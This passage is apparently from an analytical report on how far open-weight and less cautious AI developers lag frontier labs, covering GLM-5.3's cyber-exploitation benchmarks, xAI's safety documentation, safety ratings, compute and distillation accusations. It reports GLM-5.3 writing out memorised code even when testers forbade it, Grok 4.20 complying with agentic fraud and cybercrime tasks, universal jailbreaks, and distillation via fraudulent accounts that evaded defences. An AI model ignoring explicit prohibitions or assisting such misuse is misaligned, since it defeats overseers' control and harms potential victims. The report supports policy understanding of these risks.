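Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding. It sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and it had justified restricting Mythos Preview partly by predicting that the ability would spread. Evidence that a free rival is dangerous also strengthens the case for regulating open-weight models. The Trump administration appeared to be considering such regulation in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. But a company gains little from telling customers that a cheaper model nearly equals its own, and the Japanese and American government results also make it hard to dismiss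 the finding as marketing.

Z.ai also highlighted CyberGym, a test in which a model is given a description of an old flaw and must trigger a crash. GLM-5.3 came first with 84.5%. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. A lead this small means very little. Epoch AI suspected in June that the leading models had nearly reached the maximum score, and DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro scored 83.3%.

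### Complete attacks and estimates in months

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GLM-5.3 a broader test of 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, the model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover from failures (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that the two tests were not identical.

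Irregular's result can also be compared with Mythos Preview's. If GLM-5.3 never completed ten of the 13 scenarios, its average success rate per run can't be higher than

$$\frac{3}{13} \approx 23\%$$

and is probably well below that, unless it completed the other three every time. On Irregular's test, Epoch AI lists average success rates of 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Unless Irregular has made the scenarios harder since then, GLM-5.3 was worse than Mythos Preview at complete attacks. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, eight months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

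CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. According to AsiaOne, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by around four months. Four months before GLM-5.3 is mid-April, between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GPT-5.5.

Lyptus Research made another estimate by applying the time-horizon method to 291 offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models trailed by about 5.7 months. The summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives this figure for GLM-5, an earlier model from Z.ai. The horizons of models released since 2024 also happen to double every 5.7 months, so a model that far behind can handle tasks about half as long, or roughly an hour and a half compared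 with three hours for the frontier of February 2026. The study predates Mythos Preview, and its horizons depend heavily on how much text the evaluators let a model process. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when they raised the limit from two million tokens to ten million.

| Open-weight model | Evaluation | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI, internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
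| GLM-5 | Lyptus Research, time horizons | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, two main cyber tests | 4.3 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, September assessment | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, full successes on ExploitBench | 4.2 months to announcement, 4.7 to download |
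| Leading open-weight models of 2026 | Epoch AI, cyber index | 6 to 7 months on average |

The lag in the last row is longer than most of the others partly because it is an average over days rather than a lag at release. Even so, the average lag on Epoch AI's general index was shorter, at four months.

CAISI put the lag at about four months for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 matched a model from before the April jump, while GLM-5.3 came close to models from after it, so Z.ai must have improved far faster than the old trend between June and August.

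### Why GLM-5.3 was closer to Mythos Preview on one test

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for this kind of work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company used reinforcement learning in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces than for GLM-5.2, including some that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. AI agents built many of the workspaces because Z.ai needed more than its own developers could make. A computer can check whether an exploit works by running it, so exploitation suits reinforcement learning for the same reason that mathematics and code did in R1. Z.ai reported that cyber ability developed faster than it had expected, and GLM-5.3 doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench although the company hadn't set out to do that.

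Gains from this kind of training can be narrow, and GLM-5.3's results on ExploitGym suggest that some of them were. ExploitBench covers only V8, while ExploitGym also includes flaws in the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, and counts only full successes. In Z.ai's own tests, with a six-hour limit per task, GLM-5.3 exploited 130 of 869 flaws, compared with 120 for Opus 4.8, 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3's clear lead over Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench nearly disappeared on this wider range of software, and it exploited only about half as many flaws as the two newest models.

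GLM-5.3 may also have benefited from remembering its training data. The flaws in ExploitBench and their fixes are public, as are working exploits for some of them, so any of these could be in a model's training data. In another experiment, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when Irregular forbade it. Closed models also rely on memory in this way, so it's unclear whether memory narrows the gap or just raises all models' scores.

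A complete attack also requires much more than one exploit. The model has to work out where it is in the network, choose what to try next and follow a plan for hours. GLM-5.2 had already shown this pattern, trailing by four months on short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated network.

The claim that GLM-5.3 was "nearly as good as Mythos" was true for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but for little else. Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. Z.ai's own table shows that GLM-5.3 could tie with Mythos Preview on a test and still be 20 points or more behind the new frontier.

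The relevant lag depends on the attacker. A skilled attacker who can already plan an attack and move through a network may need a model only for the hardest technical step, and the lag for that step was about four months. An attacker who wants a model to do everything would have had to wait longer.

### Z.ai's staged release

Z.ai took more precautions with GLM-5.3 than open-weight developers usually do. It held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model further and strengthened its safeguards. Paying customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service, but KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company initially limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. Z.ai therefore copied part of Anthropic's approach, but for a much shorter time. OpenAI and Anthropic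 kept requiring organizations to register before using their strongest cyber models, whereas Z.ai's restrictions stopped being effective once anyone could download the weights. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged this.

Z.ai had also been looking for flaws, with partners including Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports a total of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. It describes 1,097 as medium to high severity, while Axios describes over 1,000 as critical or high. Z.ai opened a site to disclose the vulnerabilities and offered to scan open-source projects at their maintainers' request.

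Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders very little time to fix software. If they need six months on average, as in Commey's example, about 7% of them finish within two weeks and 54% within the 4.7 months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. The six-month average is invented, but for any realistic figure the delay adds little to the time defenders already had after Anthropic's announcement. The delay was probably more useful for testing the model than for protecting anyone else, though the benefit to testing also seems limited, since Fasano and colleagues found the released model's safeguards weak.

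### What defenders did with the interval

Defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded by 21 large organizations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The real increase is probably larger, because flaws take time to appear in the records.

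Part of this would have happened with any good model and enough money. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Palo Alto Networks, by contrast, said frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage for defenders was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves scarce human time.

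But a discovered vulnerability remains dangerous until the developer fixes it and users install the fix, so the count of 10,000 is a poor measure of how much safer the software was by the end of August. The fixes also create a risk, because an attacker can study a published patch to learn what was wrong. ExploitBench gives a model both the flaw and its patch, and measures how well the model could take advantage of users who haven't updated. In April, Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase over the following months.

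The interval also favoured large organizations. A company in Project Glasswing had nearly five months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights came out, while a small business had only the public warning and depended on its suppliers for updates. Open-weight models could help defenders who never got access to the American ones. Axios reports that Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from assisting. The same article mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which the attackers used open-source AI agents, according to researchers at the security firm Dream.

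After the weights came out, companies had to decide which flaws to fix first, and Japan's AI Safety Institute has proposed using tests of open-weight models to help. 日本時事新聞 explains that a company would check which flaws an open-weight model has been shown to exploit, whether the company uses the affected software, and whether outsiders can reach that software. It would then weigh the results alongside the usual severity ratings and lists of flaws that criminals already exploit. The institute hasn't yet tested whether this leads to better decisions. It also warned against delaying a fix just because a model failed to exploit a flaw, since the institute's own first test had missed nearly everything GLM-5.3 could do.

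## Less cautious developers that keep their models closed

A developer can be less cautious without publishing weights. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, a closed model, without a safety report. By Epoch AI's scores, it matched OpenAI's o3, which was 2.8 months older. The first open-weight model to match o3 came out 9.4 months after o3. If Grok 4's safeguards were weaker than o3's, anyone tracking only open-weight models would have overestimated how long a less cautious developer took to match o3 by more than six months.

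### xAI's releases

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and *Grok 4.5 Launch*, a newsletter article, reports that the company renamed itself SpaceXAI that July.

| Model | Release | Position relative to the frontier | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | Matched o3 after 2.8 months (ECI) | None at launch, model card later |
| Grok 4.20 | March 10, 2026, for developers | – | System card four weeks later |
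| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | At least 2.5 months behind (Artificial Analysis index) | Model card dated six days later |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | Level with GPT-5.6 Sol on nine tests combined | Model card, reportedly missing at launch |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21, 2026 | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on five of seven tests (SpaceXAI) | Model card |

xAI was already close to the leaders with Grok 3. The small version, Grok-3 mini, scores 141.19 on the ECI, less than half a point below o3-mini, which OpenAI had released 19 days before xAI announced it. The version that Epoch AI scored came out in April 2025, about two months after o3-mini.

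Grok 4 scores 147.43, just above o3 (147.27) and just below o3-pro, which OpenAI had released the month before. The lag was 6.6 months, counted from o3's announcement. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI had not published a system card, the report on safety tests that leading laboratories usually release with a new model. Outsiders therefore had no way to check Grok 4's safeguards, though the missing report doesn't prove that they were weak.

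xAI's later tests suggest that the omission mattered. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4 has a score of 55% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% seven months after Grok 4's release, and none of the open-weight models that Reflection AI tested exceeded 55% until GLM-5.2, after 11 months. If these scores are comparable, the open-weight lag on this test was more than twice the five months estimated from Claude Opus 4.5. It also means that xAI released one of the strongest models in virology without publishing any safety tests, in the same month that OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution.

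The Grok 4.20 card was more informative. xAI reported that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, but complied with 30% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will commit fraud, cybercrime and harassment. In an automated audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of scenarios where the operator's instructions encouraged it, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI said the rate rose because the model had become better at following such instructions. It gave outside testers an early version of the model, but didn't name them or publish their findings. xAI also mistakenly wrote that the model did worse than people on a test of genetic cloning, although the card's own table gives the model 67% and people 60%.

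Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 was 2.5 months old by then, so Grok 4.5 lagged the frontier by at least that long. But Vals AI's *Grok 4.5* ranks the model 37th of 45 on a different index, so how close it is to the frontier depends heavily on the tests used.

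SpaceXAI again released a model, Grok 4.5, before its safety documentation, as Park (2026) noted in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. SpaceXAI wrote in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) that the document's main purpose was to describe what the model can do. The company reported a score of 65.5% on the virology test, above the 57.4% that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, and called the score "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold.

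SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of harmful requests when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On SpaceXAI's own hacking test, Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of harmful or dual-use requests, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.8 and 25.0% for GPT-5.5. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in Grok 4.5. FAR.AI also found them in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this weakness isn't limited to developers with poor safety ratings.

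SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) covered the next release on August 12. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) found that the model trailed its rivals on coding. It also criticized SpaceXAI for releasing a second model in a row without a model card, but there is a *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from SpaceXAI, which covers jailbreaks and refusals of weapons requests.

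SpaceXAI moved closer to its rivals' safety practices with Grok 4.7. Its *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes entirely new safeguards and invitation-only access for security partners to the model's offensive cyber abilities. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* links to an official model card with safeguard tests. Grok 4.7 scored 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 57.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. A month later Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an open-weight developer may have overtaken SpaceXAI on long terminal tasks.

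### Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen Max

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but released Muse Spark as a closed model on April 8, 2026. Muse Spark scores 155.11 on the ECI, just below Claude Opus 4.6 (155.28), which came out two months earlier. The most recent frontier model it outscored was GPT-5.2 Pro (154.19), released 3.9 months before Muse Spark. By either comparison, Meta was closer to the frontier than any open-weight developer that month.

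Alibaba's closed models have done worse. Qwen3-Max (144.94), from September 2025, scores slightly lower than a Qwen model whose weights Alibaba had published two months earlier (145.81). Qwen 3.6 Max (150.16) came out on April 20, 2026, and scores barely higher than GPT-5, which was released 8.4 months earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a higher score, on the same day as Qwen 3.6 Max.

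### How outsiders rate caution

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven experts graded them in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The areas contain 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test a model before release, or protects whistleblowers. The experts decide how much each indicator counts. The institute averages their grades within each area and then across areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

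In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from July 2025, xAI scored 1.23 and Meta 1.06. In a later assessment, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and xAI fell to 0.65, an F. Reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and nothing in its safety framework that connected a worrying test result to a decision about release. xAI was also criticized because Grok had generated sexualized images of real people, including minors. Meta rose to 1.32, partly because it published a more detailed framework, though reviewers thought the framework dealt poorly with chemical and biological risks.

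SaferAI, another non-profit, rates only companies' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage extreme risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and assigns responsibility for them. In its first ratings, from October 2024, SaferAI gave xAI 0 out of 5 and Anthropic 2.2, according to TIME. In 2025, after xAI had written a framework, SaferAI gave xAI 18%, Meta 22% and Anthropic 35%.

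A simpler test is whether a company has published a safety framework at all. xAI and Meta are among the twelve developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but no Chinese developer is. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral still had none in June 2026.

All these ratings reward the practices that the raters favour. SaferAI based its criteria on risk management in other dangerous industries, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explains SaferAI's preference for numerical limits on risk. A company that relied on good judgement would score badly on these criteria. xAI's framework uses numerical benchmarks, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still considered its thresholds non-binding. The institute also gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, though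 a company can reject that call and still test its models carefully.

The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, can't verify what companies report, and often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. These limits may hurt Chinese companies' scores most, although the institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce the bias. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves. The ratings are therefore better evidence about a company's general habits than about the safeguards on one release, which determine whether someone can misuse it.

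The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached dangerous limits. Yet Anthropic's overall score barely changed, from 2.64 in July 2025 to 2.66 a year later. The score averages many practices, so it can stay nearly the same even when a developer abandons an important one. If the leading developers relax their safeguards, a less cautious developer can also stand out less without improving its own.

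### Whether the least cautious developers are furthest behind

The table shows how many months before each model's release the frontier first exceeded that model's score. It uses Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, except for Grok 4.5, whose figure comes from its rank on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Developer | Safety Index score, July 2026 | Model | Weights | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2.66, 2.28, 2.01 | Record-setting models | Closed | 0 |
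| Meta | 1.32 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Closed | 2.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | Open | 8.0, or less than 5 with September's scores |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | Qwen 3.6 Max, April 2026 | Closed | 6.4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4, July 2025 | Closed | about 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Closed | at least 2.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Open | at least 7.5 |

The three companies with the highest safety ratings are also the three that set the records, but among the others the rating is a poor predictor of lag. xAI has a lower rating than Alibaba and Z.ai but has probably been closer to the frontier than either. Grok 4 is weaker evidence of this than Grok 4.5, because xAI still ranked fourth for safety when Grok 4 came out. Mistral fits the expected pattern of lower-rated companies lagging further behind, since it has the lowest rating, 0.33, and was well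 over a year behind on the ECI by February 2026. However, Meta was also well over a year behind until it released Muse Spark.

Some of these lags depend on small differences in score. Qwen 3.6 Max scored 0.05 points below GPT-5 Pro, and a slightly higher score would have cut its lag to 5.0 months. The index also leaves out Moonshot, which had the best open-weight model that spring.

Money and computing power probably matter more than caution. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5 and about 86 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5. A developer with that much computing power can stay close to the frontier whatever its attitude to safety.

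### What a developer can still do with a closed model

The developer of a closed model can monitor and close accounts, fix a jailbreak for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Governments can also intervene. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 the same month, and a similar order could not have removed them from the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

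The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

Control over a closed model helps only if the developer uses it. In April 2026, xAI was still saying it would explore real-time safety monitoring to stop Grok 4.20 from carrying out harmful tasks. The sexualized images are another example, because xAI ran the service that produced them.

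xAI could still have tightened Grok 4's safeguards or taken it offline in the 6.6 months between its release and the release of the first open-weight model to match o3.

A closed service like xAI's may matter more to unskilled attackers, who can use it with an account and no hardware of their own. Attackers who want to retrain the model or avoid leaving records with a company have more reason to wait for the weights.

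## What makes the delay longer or shorter

The leading laboratories have roughly ten times as much computing power as many of their followers. At a typical pace of technical progress, that difference alone would put the followers about two years behind. On most tests they are only three to six months behind, probably in large part because they can copy. They know in advance what works, use published methods and train on the answers of the leaders' models. They also do better on public tests than on private ones, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, but some can be roughly estimated.

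### Computing power and chip export controls

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Most of this money goes on experiments rather than the final training run, so a company with less computing power can test fewer ideas. It also has to train smaller models.

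The ratio is similar for individual models. In testimony to Congress in April 2025, Fist calculated that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have taken three months on about 20,000 chips of the type available to DeepSeek. Training DeepSeek-V3 took the same time on about 2,000. Yet V3, which came out six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored higher on the ECI.

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to preserve its lead. Epoch AI expects these controls and China's weak domestic chipmaking to keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years. But Chinese companies can rent chips through cloud services or buy smuggled ones. In July 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports. If he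 is right, Kimi K3's success is partly due to gaps in the controls rather than to clever engineering.

There is no good estimate of how many months the controls add. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the leaders' overall advantage in computing power hasn't changed much, and that this is why the lag hasn't either. Public data are better for single training runs than for whole computing budgets, and in those data the leaders' advantage in training computation has grown somewhat.

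Lambert finds it surprising that open models have stayed so close to the models of companies with vastly more resources. He suggests this may be because performance rises with the logarithm of computation. If every tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of points, a developer with ten times the computation leads by about that many points, however large the budgets become. As long as the frontier also gains points at a steady pace, the lag in months stays the same.

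### More efficient algorithms

Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter of the training computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, but it scores 22 points higher on the ECI. Better algorithms and training data in the three years between the models made this possible.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the pace of such improvements from the cost of running models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To exclude cuts in profit margins, they looked only at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer. They then divided out the falling price of hardware, which left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

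This rate is for running models, and training may have improved at a different pace. It already includes some distillation, because the researchers count every technical improvement except better hardware. The pace also varies with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold, though both figures still include the effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

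Efficiency gains help followers reach a level that leaders have already reached, but they also help leaders advance the frontier. They narrow the gap in points only if followers benefit more, and Epoch AI doubts that followers do. A shortage of chips gives companies such as DeepSeek a strong reason to save computation, which led to DeepSeek's training algorithm GRPO. But leaders can run more experiments, and they can read what followers publish. Some inventions also save more computation in larger models.

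Moonshot reported that Kimi K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. If the predecessor is Kimi K2.5, released less than six months earlier, efficiency rose at a rate of about sevenfold a year, well above the general rate. The 2.5 figure is the company's own, however.

### The lag that computing power alone would predict

Suppose that everybody uses equally good methods and that efficiency grows by a factor $g$ each year. A developer with $1/R$ of the leader's computation reaches the leader's level after $L$ years, when efficiency has grown enough to make up the difference:

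$$g^L = R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

Epoch AI estimates that training took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations for GPT-5 and $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ for Kimi K2.5, so $R$ is 11.4. Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 after 5.7 months. For efficiency alone to explain that, it would have to grow by a factor of

$$11.4^{12/5.7} \approx 168$$

every year. At threefold a year, Kimi K2.5 would have needed 2.2 years, or about 27 months.

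The next table repeats the calculation for three other pairs of models with similar ECI scores. The last column divides each pair's compute ratio by the progress expected over the actual lag, at a rate of threefold per year. The result is the part of the leader's advantage that this progress doesn't explain.

| Leader and follower | Ratio of computation | Actual lag | Lag predicted at threefold a year | Unexplained factor |
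|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Qwen2-72B | 7 | 14.8 months | 21 months | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 6.2 months | 25 months | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.3 | 3.1 months | 23 months | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 11.4 | 5.7 months | 27 months | 6.8 |

Ordinary progress nearly explains how Alibaba matched GPT-4. In the three later cases, the followers did about six times better than it predicts.

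An error in the GPT-5 figure, which Epoch AI labels speculative, can't explain this. The unexplained factor would fall to 1 only if GPT-5 had used less than half as much computation as GPT-4. The two rows above the GPT-5 row don't depend on that figure.

Training towards tests probably accounts for part of the unexplained factor. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, and the ECI consists mostly of public tests. If Kimi K2.5's true lag behind GPT-5 was 11.4 months instead of 5.7, the unexplained factor falls from 6.8 to 4.

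The leaders may also use more computation than they need to reach their scores, because they have to train large models before anyone knows the best way to do it. Grok 4, for example, scores lower than GPT-5 even though its training run was probably much larger. A follower can avoid some of these mistakes.

The predicted lag depends most on the assumed rate of progress. At 31-fold a year, the fastest rate in Gundlach and colleagues' data, the predicted lag behind GPT-5 is 8.5 months, not much longer than the actual one. That rate is too high for this purpose because it includes the effects of falling hardware prices and stronger competition. But if efficiency at the frontier improves much faster than threefold a year, copying and distillation explain less of the difference between the predicted and actual lags.

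### Copied methods, staff and knowing that something is possible

A follower that knows a method works can avoid most of the search for it. Cottier guesses that this saved about six months in the case of GPT-3.

An example from biology suggests that even an outline of a method can help others replicate a system quickly. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a system similar to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, within seven months, when DeepMind had published only the outline of its approach. Both systems predict the shapes of proteins. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much computation.

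Epoch AI calls the boost from knowing that something is possible a "four minute mile" effect. Once one laboratory has a breakthrough, others commit staff and computing power to reproducing it. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers followed within months. Epoch AI's writer had heard that Anthropic re-created the method in about two weeks, which is hearsay but plausible for a company with plenty of computing power and a strong starting model.

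Copying takes a minimum amount of time. Even a company that understood everything about a new model on release day might need three months to train its own, while the leaders keep improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they have to work things out for themselves despite copying.

People also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs, and not only to the followers. Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, for example, but many others leave universities for the richest laboratories. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that American pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. It also notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions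 stay there.

Lambert writes that Chinese developers have an advantage because they build openly on one another's work, while people in Silicon Valley exchange secrets with friends after work. A method that one Chinese company works out can therefore reach the others quickly, which would shorten the whole group's lag more than its best developer's.

Nobody has estimated, in months, how much staff moves or this kind of sharing affect the delay. Economists have found that when other firms in the same field increase their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3%. Epoch AI cites this as a sign that companies do benefit from each other's research, but too little to offset a tenfold difference in computing power, though it admits that the two aren't directly comparable.

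### Distillation: accusations and answers

American companies say that Chinese rivals train on the outputs of their models without permission. In a memo to a US House committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. OpenAI said it had detected new methods of evading its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

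Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, partly because technical data about the requests matched specific researchers at DeepSeek and the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

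In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign, which Lawfare reports ran from April 22 to June 5 and involved 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had named seven China-based laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges.

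An exchange can be short or long, so these counts say little about the amount of training material. Epoch AI uses Lambert's suggestion of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, the amounts would be:

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, very roughly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
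| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 290 billion |
| Alibaba, operation in the September report | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

The two Alibaba rows may overlap. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba could have collected far more than that, but DeepSeek could have collected less than half as much. DeepSeek's requests may have been more useful than one would expect from their number, since Anthropic says some of them used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

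OpenAI made a further accusation on September 30 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in the first week of July. OpenAI linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

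The US government sided with the companies on September 8, when several agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese firms of distilling American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole.

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to Anthropic's February accusation when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not answer the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. But China's commerce ministry responded to the September advisory. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called the claims groundless, described distillation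 as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers.

That reply is right about distillation, which Anthropic itself calls a widely used and legitimate method when a company applies it to its own models. But the reply doesn't address the alleged fake accounts.

### How much distillation shortens the lag

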